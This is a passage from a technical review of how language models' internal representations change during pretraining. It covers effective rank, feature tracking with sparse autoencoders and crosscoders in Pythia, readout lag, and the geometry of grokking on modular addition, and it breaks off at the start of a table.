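To connect the phases to behavior, the researchers measured how closely each Pythia model's predictions matched those of a lookup table built from its training data. The table finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and predicts whatever followed it there. The score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the model and the table assign to the correct answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. In 89 percent of cases the matching run was at most five tokens long, so the score mostly reflects how closely the model follows n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive tokens.

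This memorization score rose during expansion, peaked near its end, and then stayed level or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time memorization leveled off, so most of the gain came during compression. The researchers conclude that models learn short-context statistics during expansion and long-range dependencies during compression.

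The memorization half of that account has better support, since the score directly measures agreement with short phrases. A jump in TriviaQA accuracy is weaker evidence about long-range dependencies, because accuracy can jump even when the underlying improvement is gradual. In the small transformers of *The Geometric Anatomy*, the log-probability of the right answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50 percent. Outputs also depend on the readout, which is still changing early in training, so a model's answers can lag behind its representation. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia-1B the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000. The model's own readout of the hidden state favored "is", but the readout from the end of training favored the correct "are".

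The researchers also correlated effective rank with SciQ accuracy across each model's checkpoints, and found correlations between −0.62 and −0.89 in six models. The p-values are tiny, but they overstate the evidence, because checkpoints from one run are not independent and any two quantities that trend over training will be correlated. Wang counts a whole run as one observation for this reason, which would leave six observations from two model families. The sign of the correlation also depends on how many checkpoints come from the phase when rank was rising and how many from the phase when it was falling, because SciQ accuracy improved during both.

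*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, based on 108 small models trained under different settings. It focused on the effective rank of the readout matrix. A higher rank tended to go with a lower loss, but 4-million-parameter models with nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 10 to 80 percent of the maximum. Batch size and weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, strongly influenced the readout matrix's effective rank. The effective rank of the last-layer hidden states varied little between settings and didn't explain differences in performance either. The largest model had only 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, so the results may not hold for models the size of OLMo-2 7B.

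*The Geometric Anatomy* reports that the rank collapsed and recovered before models learned each of the hard tasks tested. Pythia-2.8B, for example, learned a logical deduction task some 49,000 steps after the recovery. This is weak evidence that the rank can predict when an ability will appear, because the rank reaches its minimum very early whatever the task is and so precedes any ability that takes long to learn. Among the hard tasks, the rank at the minimum did not predict which one a model would learn first.

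### A toy model of the phases

For a possible cause, the researchers turned to a model small enough to analyze. Let $F$ hold the hidden states, with one row per example and $d$ columns, and let $W$ be the readout, with one column per token, so that $FW$ gives the scores. Let $A$ be the predicted probabilities minus the correct answers (1 for the right token, 0 for the others). If training can adjust each example's hidden state separately, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

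$$\dot F=-\eta AW^\top,\qquad \dot W=-\eta F^\top A$$

It follows that $F^\top F$ and $WW^\top$ change at the same rate. If they start out equal they stay equal, and then the hidden states and the readout share their principal directions and singular values $s_i$. Each singular value obeys

$$\dot s_i=-\eta\,g_i\,s_i,\qquad g_i=u_i^\top A\,v_i$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the patterns over examples and over tokens that belong to direction $i$, and $g_i$ measures how much of the remaining error lies along it. Directions that are already large grow faster. That alone wouldn't change the effective rank, because if every direction grew by the same percentage, the shares would stay as they were. The rank moves because $g_i$ differs between directions, and this is where the data come in.

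In the simulation, frequent tokens separate first, while the directions of the hidden states and the readout align. Predictions for the frequent tokens then become more confident, and the effective rank rises. Because there are fewer dimensions than tokens, no free direction is left when the rare tokens start to separate. The model reuses the existing directions, the largest grows fastest, and the effective rank falls. This late fall disappears if all tokens are equally frequent, if there are about as many dimensions as tokens, or if training minimizes squared error instead of cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

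Skewed token frequencies and a narrow hidden state are enough to produce the pattern in a linear model with a handful of tokens, but it is not known whether they cause it in transformers. Ordinary language models always have both, so finding out would require training a model without one or the other. The small transformers in *The Geometric Anatomy* come close to this test, because their hidden states (128 to 1,024 units) are wider than their vocabulary (41 characters). Their representations still collapsed and recovered, which is compatible with the linear model, in which only the late compression requires a narrow hidden state.

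### Removing the largest directions

The researchers also checked how much the dominant directions matter for SciQ, where guessing among four options gives 0.25.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

The ten largest directions are not necessary, and they are far from sufficient. Removing the top 50 also barely changes accuracy, leaving it at 0.835 and 0.970.

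The researchers take this as an argument for measures that use the full list of variances instead of the first few. It is also a reason not to read much into those measures. Effective rank weights directions by variance, and here the model doesn't need the directions with the most variance to answer SciQ questions. In the example with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, deleting the largest direction would raise the effective rank from 2.6 to 3, so a deletion like that can change the rank considerably without affecting accuracy. The check also doesn't show whether the late compression helped, which would require undoing the compression and testing the model again.

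### After pretraining

The same researchers followed Tülu 3.1, an assistant built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, through three further stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses raised the effective rank, as did direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The effective rank fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded results that can be checked automatically, such as correct answers to math problems.

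They associate the fall with less varied answers. On a set of competition math problems, the model after reinforcement learning beat its predecessor with 16 attempts per problem but lost to it with 256. For fine-tuning, they suggest that expansion helps a model memorize its examples at the expense of other data. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one dialogue collection. With longer pretraining, the loss improved on held-out dialogues from that collection but leveled off or got slightly worse on another. This evidence is indirect because the experiment varied the amount of pretraining, which changes many things besides the rank.

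Wang shows that a rising effective rank can mislead, because the model with the highest rank can be the worst one. After repeated training on the same eight examples, Qwen3-0.6B had an effective rank of 329, compared with 175 for a normally fine-tuned copy, but its loss on new text was 75 percent higher.

A falling rank is just as ambiguous. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that an invertible change to the hidden states, undone in the next layer, can produce any feasible effective rank without changing the model's information or behavior. They conclude that "spectral compression alone cannot identify information loss". They also pretrained small transformers on sequences from a known random process, then post-trained them on rewards that depended on only part of the process's hidden state. The share of variance devoted to the rest of that state fell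 by up to a factor of a thousand. Yet wherever that information helped to predict the next token, probes still recovered it at more than 90 percent of the original level, unless the training included weight decay. The fall in Tülu's rank could be a similar rescaling. Probes before and after the fall would help to tell, and would also be needed to find out whether reinforcement learning changed the directions themselves.

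A nearly unchanged rank doesn't show that a model's behavior is unchanged, at least when the rank is measured on weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the weight update from post-training Qwen3-0.6B with a random update of the same size. The real update changed the weights' effective rank by 0.13 percent and produced a working assistant. The random update changed it by 0.5 percent and cut accuracy on grade-school math from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent.

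### Two groups of layers in Pythia-1B

The measurements so far are mostly of the last layer. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) follows every layer of Pythia-1B through 19 checkpoints, using 1,000 sentences and two measures. The first is the entropy of the variance shares as before, but computed over the tokens within a sentence, without subtracting their mean, and then averaged over sentences. It is low if a sentence's hidden states lie along a few directions. The second is curvature, the average angle between consecutive steps $v_k$ and $v_{k+1}$, where $v_k=z_{k+1}-z_k$ and $z_k$ is the hidden state at token $k$. A sentence whose states lie along a straight line, in order, has zero curvature.

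Early in training, the layers had similar entropy and curvature, but they diverged after about step 4,000. Layers 4 to 15 settled at low values of both, while the embedding, the first three layers and the last layer stayed higher. The interquartile range across layers more than doubled for entropy, from 0.31 to 0.81, and quadrupled for curvature, to 0.060.

The spread clearly shows that layers drift apart, but Liu and colleagues told the clustering algorithm to find two groups, so its result is not evidence that there are exactly two. When they left out or resampled checkpoints, nearly every layer stayed in its group. This shows that the assignment is stable, but not that two groups fit better than three.

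Liu and colleagues mainly studied brains, but one of their results shows how correlations across checkpoints can mislead. As training went on, entropy fell and the model's activity became better at predicting brain scans of people reading the same sentences, so the two correlated at about −0.60. Once they controlled for the training step and for fixed differences between layers, the relation turned positive in all six brain measures, while the relation between curvature and brain prediction stayed negative. The SciQ correlations lack these controls.

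### Equal rank with different directions

Two checkpoints can have the same effective rank without sharing any directions. If one spreads its variance equally over units 1 to 4 and the other over units 5 to 8, both have an effective rank of 4, but a probe trained on the first extracts no information from the second. The three phases therefore don't show whether a model keeps its old directions and adds new ones as it expands, or replaces them all. They also don't show whether compression returns the model to directions it used before.

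Testing whether a network keeps the same directions during training requires a measure of overlap, such as the average cosine of the angles between the main directions at two checkpoints, or a dictionary that tracks individual features through training. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports such an overlap for the weights of small networks that grok, meaning that they start to do well on new examples long after fitting the training data. Across 15 runs, the 89 strongest directions when accuracy on new examples jumped had an overlap of 0.837 with the final ones, compared with 0.773 for random directions. The overlap reached 0.98 only tens of thousands of steps later, so most of the final set of directions formed after the jump in accuracy.

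## Individual features followed through pretraining

Researchers test whether a model keeps or replaces its directions during training by splitting its hidden states into features and following each feature across checkpoints. The splitting is fairly routine, but following a feature is harder because nothing identifies it as the same feature at a later checkpoint.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds another network's activity from a few entries in a long list. Given an activity vector $x$, it computes

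$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list $f$, called the code, is much longer than $x$. Its entry $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, and column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction. The rebuilt activity $\hat x$ is therefore a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, give a standard training objective:

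$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the sum penalizes every active feature, so most entries of $f$ end up at zero. The sum includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because otherwise training could halve every $f_i$ and double every $d_i$, which would lower the penalty without changing $\hat x$.

The whole set of features is called a dictionary. People interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and describing what those texts have in common, such as plural nouns for groups of people.

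A dictionary applies only to the checkpoint it was trained on. Feature 17 in the dictionary for step 1,000 has no special relation to feature 17 in the dictionary for step 10,000. Dictionaries trained with different random seeds also learn partly different features, according to evidence cited by He and colleagues. If a feature has no counterpart at the next checkpoint, the model may have dropped it, or the new dictionary may have divided the same activity differently.

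### Matching separate dictionaries

One solution is to train the dictionaries separately and then match their features between consecutive checkpoints. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features have life history. And we should care* for four layers of Pythia-160M and four of Pythia-410M, at seven checkpoints each.

1. Run the same 20,000 tokens through both checkpoints, and record how active each feature is on each token.
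2. Correlate every feature at the earlier checkpoint with every feature at the later one.
3. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.
4. Keep a pair only if its correlation is at least 0.5.

An unmatched feature counts as born if it comes from the later checkpoint and as dead if it comes from the earlier one. A chain of matches across checkpoints gives a feature's history. The matching does not use the features' directions, so it still works if training rotates the whole activity space.

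The obvious baseline is to match two dictionaries trained with different seeds on the same checkpoint. Any births and deaths would then be false alarms, because the model hasn't changed. Stecher and colleagues ran a weaker check, repeating the analysis from other random initializations, and the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12 percent. This suggests the count is fairly stable, but the features themselves could still differ.

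In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. It's hard to tell whether hundreds of features died or the dictionary could no longer separate them. The layer itself changed, as its effective rank fell from 84 to 28, and later to 13. But the dictionary had also stopped working, because replacing the layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction of it hurt the model more than replacing it with a constant average. A shortage of training data for the dictionary didn't cause the drop, since ten times as much data gave 38 features at the final checkpoint instead of 37.

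### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by fitting one dictionary to all checkpoints at once. Let $x^{(t)}$ be the activity at checkpoint $t$ for some token. Then

$$f=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}x^{(t)}+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x^{(t)}=W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}f+b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. The same token goes through every checkpoint, and each checkpoint's encoder contributes to a single shared code. Each checkpoint's decoder then rebuilds its own activity from that code. Feature $i$ thus has one strength per token, shared by all checkpoints, but a separate direction $d_i^{(t)}$ at each checkpoint.

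The training loss penalizes $f_i\|d_i^{(t)}\|$ at every checkpoint, so training shrinks $d_i^{(t)}$ almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations. The length of $d_i^{(t)}$ therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint $t$, and the angle between $d_i^{(s)}$ and $d_i^{(t)}$ indicates how far its direction has rotated between checkpoints $s$ and $t$.

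The code draws on activity from all checkpoints, so it can contain information that an early checkpoint doesn't have yet. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, checked for this by using linear probes to predict from one checkpoint's activity alone whether a feature was active. The probes' error tended to be lower when $d_i^{(t)}$ was longer (average correlation −0.87), so a long vector usually means that the checkpoint itself contains the feature.

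How a feature's strength appears to change over training depends on the dictionary's settings, though. He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the weights of Pythia's readout and sorted the features by when they were strong. For Pythia-160M, the share of "persistent" features rose from 1 to 83 percent as they raised the penalty on active features. Changing the seed shifted the shares by only about a percentage point. The choice of checkpoints matters too. In Pythia-1B, 24 percent of the features were strong early and then decayed, but only 0.02 percent did so when the fit left out checkpoints before step 256.

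Matching and crosscoders both identify a feature by the inputs that activate it, so they can follow a feature whose direction changes while those inputs stay the same. If a direction stayed in place while the inputs that activate it changed, both methods would tend to count it as two features, one that disappeared and another that appeared.

### When features form

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of both Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features for a layer of 768 units.

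Most features fell into two groups. Initialization features, already present in the untrained network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly decayed. Emergent features began to form mainly around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually, and peaked at different times after that.

Most emergent features were present at more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. The checkpoints are concentrated early in training, so this is not the same as 60 percent of training. A feature present from step 0 could reach 20 of the 32 checkpoints by step 9,000, while one that first appeared at step 1,000 would have to last until step 130,000. The figure is strong evidence of persistence for features that appeared this late.

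Emergent features also changed direction, turning by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000 and more slowly after that. At the end of training, their directions still had a clear similarity to those just after step 1,000. The slow turning is more informative than the early change, because an emergent feature hardly exists before step 1,000. Its decoder vector is very short then, so its direction may be mostly noise, and two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

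Features that form later tend to be more complex, but the tendency is modest. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of peak strength. The order was clearer in Pythia-6.9B for known types of feature, identified with simple rules. Features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

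To see which features a model uses, the researchers tested it on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which a phrase separates the subject from its verb. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the separating phrase or its end. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's choice of verb form, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. Three different features had the largest effect at different points in training, so the model kept changing how it solved the task after it had learned to solve it.

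From all this Ge and colleagues conclude that pretraining has two phases. In the statistical phase, the model learns how often each token occurs and which token tends to follow which. In the feature learning phase, it forms sparse features that share the available dimensions. They have two kinds of evidence. The model's predicted frequencies for single tokens and pairs came close to the true ones very early, when the loss was also near the lowest value that such frequencies alone allow. They also estimated how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

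$$D_i=\frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j(\hat d_i\cdot d_j)^2}$$

where $\hat d_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i=1$, and two equally strong features along the same direction have $\tfrac12$ each. The sum over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70 percent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. This resembles the early collapse and recovery of effective rank.

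The frequencies are evidence only about the model's outputs. The hidden states could still have contained other information in the early phase, and there is some evidence that they did.

### Which checkpoints use a feature

A model can contain a feature without using it, so Bayazit and colleagues measured each feature's effect on a task, in this case making verbs agree with their subjects.

To find checkpoints at which something seemed to change, they plotted each model's accuracy on the task and the cosine similarity of middle-layer activity between every pair of checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, and the activity changed a lot in the same period. They picked the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which are roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. They then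 trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time.

To attribute features to checkpoints, let $m$ be the log-probability of the wrong verb form minus that of the correct one. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in $m$ when its strength is set to zero. A positive effect means that the feature was helping. Removing 16,384 features one by one would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. The score for checkpoint $c$ is its share of the total:

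$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

If the effects of a feature at three checkpoints are 2, 1 and 1, its scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

They checked the RelIE scores by removing the ten most important features for each task, one at a time. The rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects averaged 0.95 for both Pythia and OLMo. For scores based on decoder vector lengths, which Ge and colleagues use to track features, it was only 0.79 for Pythia and 0.84 for OLMo. For one task at the two earliest Pythia checkpoints, the correlation was 0.93 with RelIE and 0.32 with lengths. Length is a reasonable sign that a feature is present, but a less reliable sign that the model relies on it.

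Because the score uses absolute values, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks "shared". A feature's effect also depends on the layers above it and the readout, so the effect can change even when the feature does not.

In Pythia-1B, the important features at 1 billion tokens responded to particular word pieces, such as the endings "-ans" and "-ists". By 4 billion tokens, broader features had appeared, such as one for plural nouns that refer to people. New features kept appearing between 4 and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy had leveled off. A few features seemed to fade and then return. One feature for "man" had an importance score of 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion.

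After 6 billion tokens of training, the multilingual model BLOOM had a separate feature for the main verb in English. Later, more of its important features were shared by several languages. Languages in Latin script shared clearly more of their top ten features at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar at both points. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation.

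Bayazit and colleagues wrote these feature descriptions themselves, without seeing the scores. The descriptions are also less complete for late checkpoints. Replacing Pythia's activity with the crosscoder's version raised the loss by 0.03 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) at 1 billion tokens, but by 0.54 nats at 286 billion.

### About fifty persistent features

Stecher and colleagues called a feature a persistent carrier if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after initialization (steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M, 73 percent of which were present by step 1,000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 59 percent of which were present by then.

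Part of this early start comes from the definition, since a feature that first appears after step 40,000 can't be stable in four checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that required all six. It left 37 carriers in Pythia-160M, all necessarily present by step 1,000. The looser rule had the same number of early carriers, so none of the carriers present at step 1,000 dropped out later.

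The total of about fifty carriers is harder to accept. Stecher and colleagues also report that 43 percent of the quarter of features with the most varied activity at step 1,000 survived to the end. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features at that point, so more than 300 would have survived, several times the number of carriers. Carriers may have had to meet further conditions.

The checkpoint schedule is too sparse to date the start precisely. It skips from step 0 to step 1,000, although Pythia has ten public checkpoints between them. The next interval is 9,000 steps long, and any feature that formed and vanished within it went uncounted. Missing these features exaggerates the reported 40-fold drop in the birth rate.

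Firing patterns, meaning the tokens on which a feature is active and how strongly, settled before directions did. At step 1,000 the carriers' firing patterns already correlated highly with their final ones, while the cosine between their early and final directions was close to that of random vectors. But the matching selected carriers for stable firing patterns and didn't take direction into account, so the selection produced some of this difference. Rotating the early activity onto the late activity before comparing directions would show whether the carriers' directions changed individually or the whole space rotated.

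Early firing patterns also helped predict which features would become carriers. Given one future carrier and one other feature, a simple classifier ranked the carrier higher about four times in five. Picking carriers out of the whole population was much harder. Of the classifier's top 37 candidates in Pythia-160M, four became carriers.

Stecher and colleagues tested whether carriers matter more than other features by removing whole groups of features from four layers at once and measuring the rise in loss. They compared the carriers with two control groups of about the same size. A feature counts as broad here if the tokens that activate it include those that activate at least ten other features, and as narrow if they include those of no other feature.

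| Features removed | Pythia-160M, nats (95% interval) | Pythia-410M, nats (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for carriers and other broad features overlap widely. The overlap doesn't rule out a difference, especially as both groups were tested on the same 32 pieces of text, but the benefit of persistence remains uncertain. In Pythia-410M, the carriers clearly have a larger effect than either control group, but narrow features have a larger effect than broad ones, the reverse of the smaller model. Persistence may well go with importance, but the two models don't consistently support the idea that broad features matter more than narrow ones.

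In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 carriers that were hardest to interpret raised the loss by 0.91 nats, about as much as removing all 51. Many of those 19 respond to broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing the other 32, which include features for discourse markers and word endings, raised the loss by 0.001 nats. The features this model depends on most seem to have more to do with how the tokenizer splits text than with concepts.

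Restoring the carriers' step-1,000 directions in the final model raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the carriers did. The directions had changed during training, which is also why old probes stop working, and the rest of the model had adapted to the new ones.

### The readout confound

The readout affects any date that depends on a model's answers. A token's score is $\ell=h\cdot w$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $w$ is the token's row in the readout. Between two checkpoints, He and colleagues split the change in this score into three terms:

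$$\Delta\ell=\Delta h\cdot w+h\cdot\Delta w+\Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

The change in the score $w \cdot h$ has three parts: the effect of the new hidden state under the old readout, the effect of the new readout on the old hidden state, and a joint effect that needs both changes. Suppose $h$ goes from (1, 1) to (1, 2) and $w$ from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 1). The score rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The hidden-state term is 0, because the old readout gives the second coordinate zero weight, and the other two terms are 1 each. Someone who looked only at the old readout would conclude that the change in the hidden state was not useful.

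A readout swap measures the middle term directly by computing scores from one checkpoint's hidden states with another checkpoint's readout. On 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 1,000 gave the right verb form 80 percent of the time with their own readout and 92.5 percent with the final one. When He and colleagues first rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57 percent. Rotation preserves the distances and angles among the readout's rows, so these weren't enough to produce the gain, which also depended on where the rows point in activity space.

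Swaps also improved ordinary next-token prediction, but mostly outside English. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss of Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states by 1.50 nats. On the English portion, which was 2 percent of that text, the same swap raised the loss by 0.73 nats. The best readout for English at that step lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats. The average therefore overstates how far the readout lagged on English, which made up most of Pythia's training data.

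To find when the readout developed, He et al. gave the crosscoder each token's row at 32 checkpoints. They combined six measures of change, such as how far features turned and how much their lengths changed, and looked for a period when all six were high. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, this period ran from step 512 to step 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of training. Of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different settings, 20 gave the same window, so it is more robust than the individual life histories. The method fixed the window's width in advance, and only two of the checkpoints fall inside it, so its edges are approximate. In OLMo-2 7B, the strongest window came at 1 to 3 percent of training but did not stand out clearly from chance.

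The rows also became more organized by meaning around this time. By step 1,000, linear probes on the rows of Pythia-160M could pick out all 35 word categories that He and colleagues tested, such as nouns for animals.

In Pythia-6.9B, the hidden states contained grammatical number before the outputs showed it. At step 512, a probe on the last hidden state told singular from plural subjects with 93 percent accuracy on nouns not in the probe's training set, but the model's own choice of verb was at chance. It was still at chance with the best readout from any other intermediate checkpoint, so a readout that develops late can't be the whole explanation. The hidden states and the readout still had to become aligned. By step 1,000 the model's own accuracy had risen, so the lag lasted less than 1,000 steps. Pythia has no public checkpoint in between that could narrow this estimate.

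This complicates the statistical phase that Ge and colleagues describe. In "The keys to the cabinet", the last word doesn't show whether the subject is singular or plural, so token pairs aren't enough to predict the verb. Pythia-6.9B was using information beyond such pairs by step 512, before most of the features that Ge and colleagues followed began to form. The readout's reorganization is less likely to affect their dates for individual features, because a middle-layer crosscoder doesn't involve the readout. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints using accuracy curves, which do involve the readout, and the steepest part of Pythia's curve overlaps the period when the readout reorganized.

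He and colleagues then trained models of 31 million parameters from the same initial weights on the same 10 billion tokens, changing only the readout's learning rate, which they multiplied by 0.25, 1 or 4. The typical readout feature peaked at step 128, 64 and 32 respectively. They also compared a probe for how common the next token is with the model's own predictions. The probe's early lead disappeared by step 1,024 at the normal and fast settings, but only by step 2,048 at the slow one. Changing a single optimizer setting can thus shift when an ability shows in a model's answers with almost no effect on the final loss. The final losses here were within 0.06 nats of each other. It is unknown how large the shift would be in a bigger model. They trained each version only once, and the readout held 42 percent of the parameters, compared with about 10 percent in Pythia-1B.

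## Small networks whose expected geometry is known in advance

For a few small tasks, the shape of a good solution follows from the task itself, so researchers can compare each checkpoint with that shape as well as with the last checkpoint. This can show that a network never reached the expected shape, or that it passed through a different arrangement on the way. Similarity to the last checkpoint always ends at 1, even if training ends in a poor solution, because the last checkpoint is compared with itself. Researchers mostly rely on that comparison for language models because nobody knows what geometry their hidden states should have.

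### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 50 + 60 is 13 modulo 97. There are 9,409 pairs $(a,b)$ modulo 97. The network typically trains on about 30 percent of them and must predict the sums for the rest.

One solution is to place the numbers on a circle, with $a$ at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega=2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and the wrapping comes for free. The network can compute the position of the sum from products of coordinates:

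$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b$$

$$\sin\omega(a+b)=\sin\omega a\cos\omega b+\cos\omega a\sin\omega b$$

From these two values, a linear readout can give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest for the correct sum. With $p=97$ and $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.998, so one circle leaves very little margin. Using several circles with different $k$ widens the margin, because different numbers are neighbors on each circle.

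The cosine between two numbers on such a circle is $\cos\omega(a-b)$, which depends only on their difference. A similarity matrix of the number embeddings therefore has stripes parallel to the diagonal. The task doesn't determine $k$, so researchers look for stripes, loops or a few dominant frequencies instead of one particular matrix.

### Geometry before and during grokking

Networks often grok this task. They fit the training pairs within a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), stay at chance on new pairs for thousands more, and then suddenly become nearly perfect. Alethea Power and coworkers described this in 2022. Howe (2026) recounts in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* that Neel Nanda and coworkers found the circular algorithm in a trained transformer in 2023 and showed that it forms gradually while test accuracy is still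 flat.

The stripes also appear early. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained a small network on addition modulo 53. The cosines between its embeddings were random at first. Stripes began to appear at epoch 300, when training accuracy peaked, and were clearer at epoch 450, when test accuracy was only starting to rise. When Salah and Yevick froze the embeddings at their random initial values, the network didn't grok. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports a similar order at four checkpoints, with the embeddings concentrating in a few frequencies after the network memorized the training data but before it generalized. Howe reports that structure formed before generalization in all 95 runs, but only 51 of those runs generalized, so the order can be checked only in those 51.

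Dimensionality also falls early. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) tracked the participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without attention. It fell below half its initial value after 19,100 steps on average, but grokking took 283,400, so the early drop is perhaps of little use for predicting when the network will generalize. Kazanskii also describes an abrupt drop close to the jump in accuracy, and that drop may be more closely tied to the circular solution.

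Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) looked for the loop itself in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*. Their method connects all points closer than some distance and then increases that distance. A ring of points becomes a loop once neighbors connect, and the loop vanishes when connections fill the middle. A loop's persistence is the range of distances over which it exists. In transformers adding modulo 197, the highest persistence of any loop rose from about 0.08 during memorization to between 0.20 and 0.25 after grokking, while the local dimension of the hidden states fell from 20–25 to about 5. The loop still formed with 10 percent of the training labels scrambled, but not when heavier scrambling prevented generalization.

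The loop appeared together with the jump in accuracy, later than Salah and Yevick's stripes. The different measures may explain the difference in timing, since stripes become visible as soon as a circle stands out slightly from the noise, but a loop persists only if the middle of the ring is fairly empty.

Weight decay probably causes the geometry to keep changing after the network has memorized its data. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves that with squared-error loss, very small weight decay and a very small learning rate, a network that has memorized its data stays near zero loss and moves in the direction that shrinks its weights fastest. For example, suppose a model with two weights, $\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, is trained only on 1 + 1 = 2, so any weights with $w_1+w_2=2$ fit. From (−1, 1), training quickly moves the weights to about (0, 2), which fits the example but can't add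 other numbers. Weight decay then slowly moves them to (1, 1), the smallest solution, which adds any two numbers. Musat also simulated modular addition with the training loss held at exactly zero. The embeddings still formed circles, and test accuracy was perfect after about 2,000 steps.

### Interventions on the geometry

A geometry that appears before grokking could still be a by-product of whatever causes grokking. In July 2026, Howe and Kazanskii each tested this possibility by changing the geometry during training.

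Howe trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss that pulls chosen examples together. Let $z_i$ be the hidden state for example $i$ after a linear map, scaled to length 1, and let $G_i$ be the other examples in its group. The extra loss is the sum, over all examples $i$, of

$$\ln\Big(\sum_{k\ne i}e^{z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}\Big)-\frac{1}{\tau\,|G_i|}\sum_{j\in G_i}z_i\cdot z_j$$

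where $\tau$ is a constant. It is low if each example is much closer to its own group than to the others. Howe kept this loss the same and varied the groups, which contained examples with the same $a+b$, examples with the same $a-b$, or random examples.

| Training | Runs that generalized within 50,000 epochs | Fastest run (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
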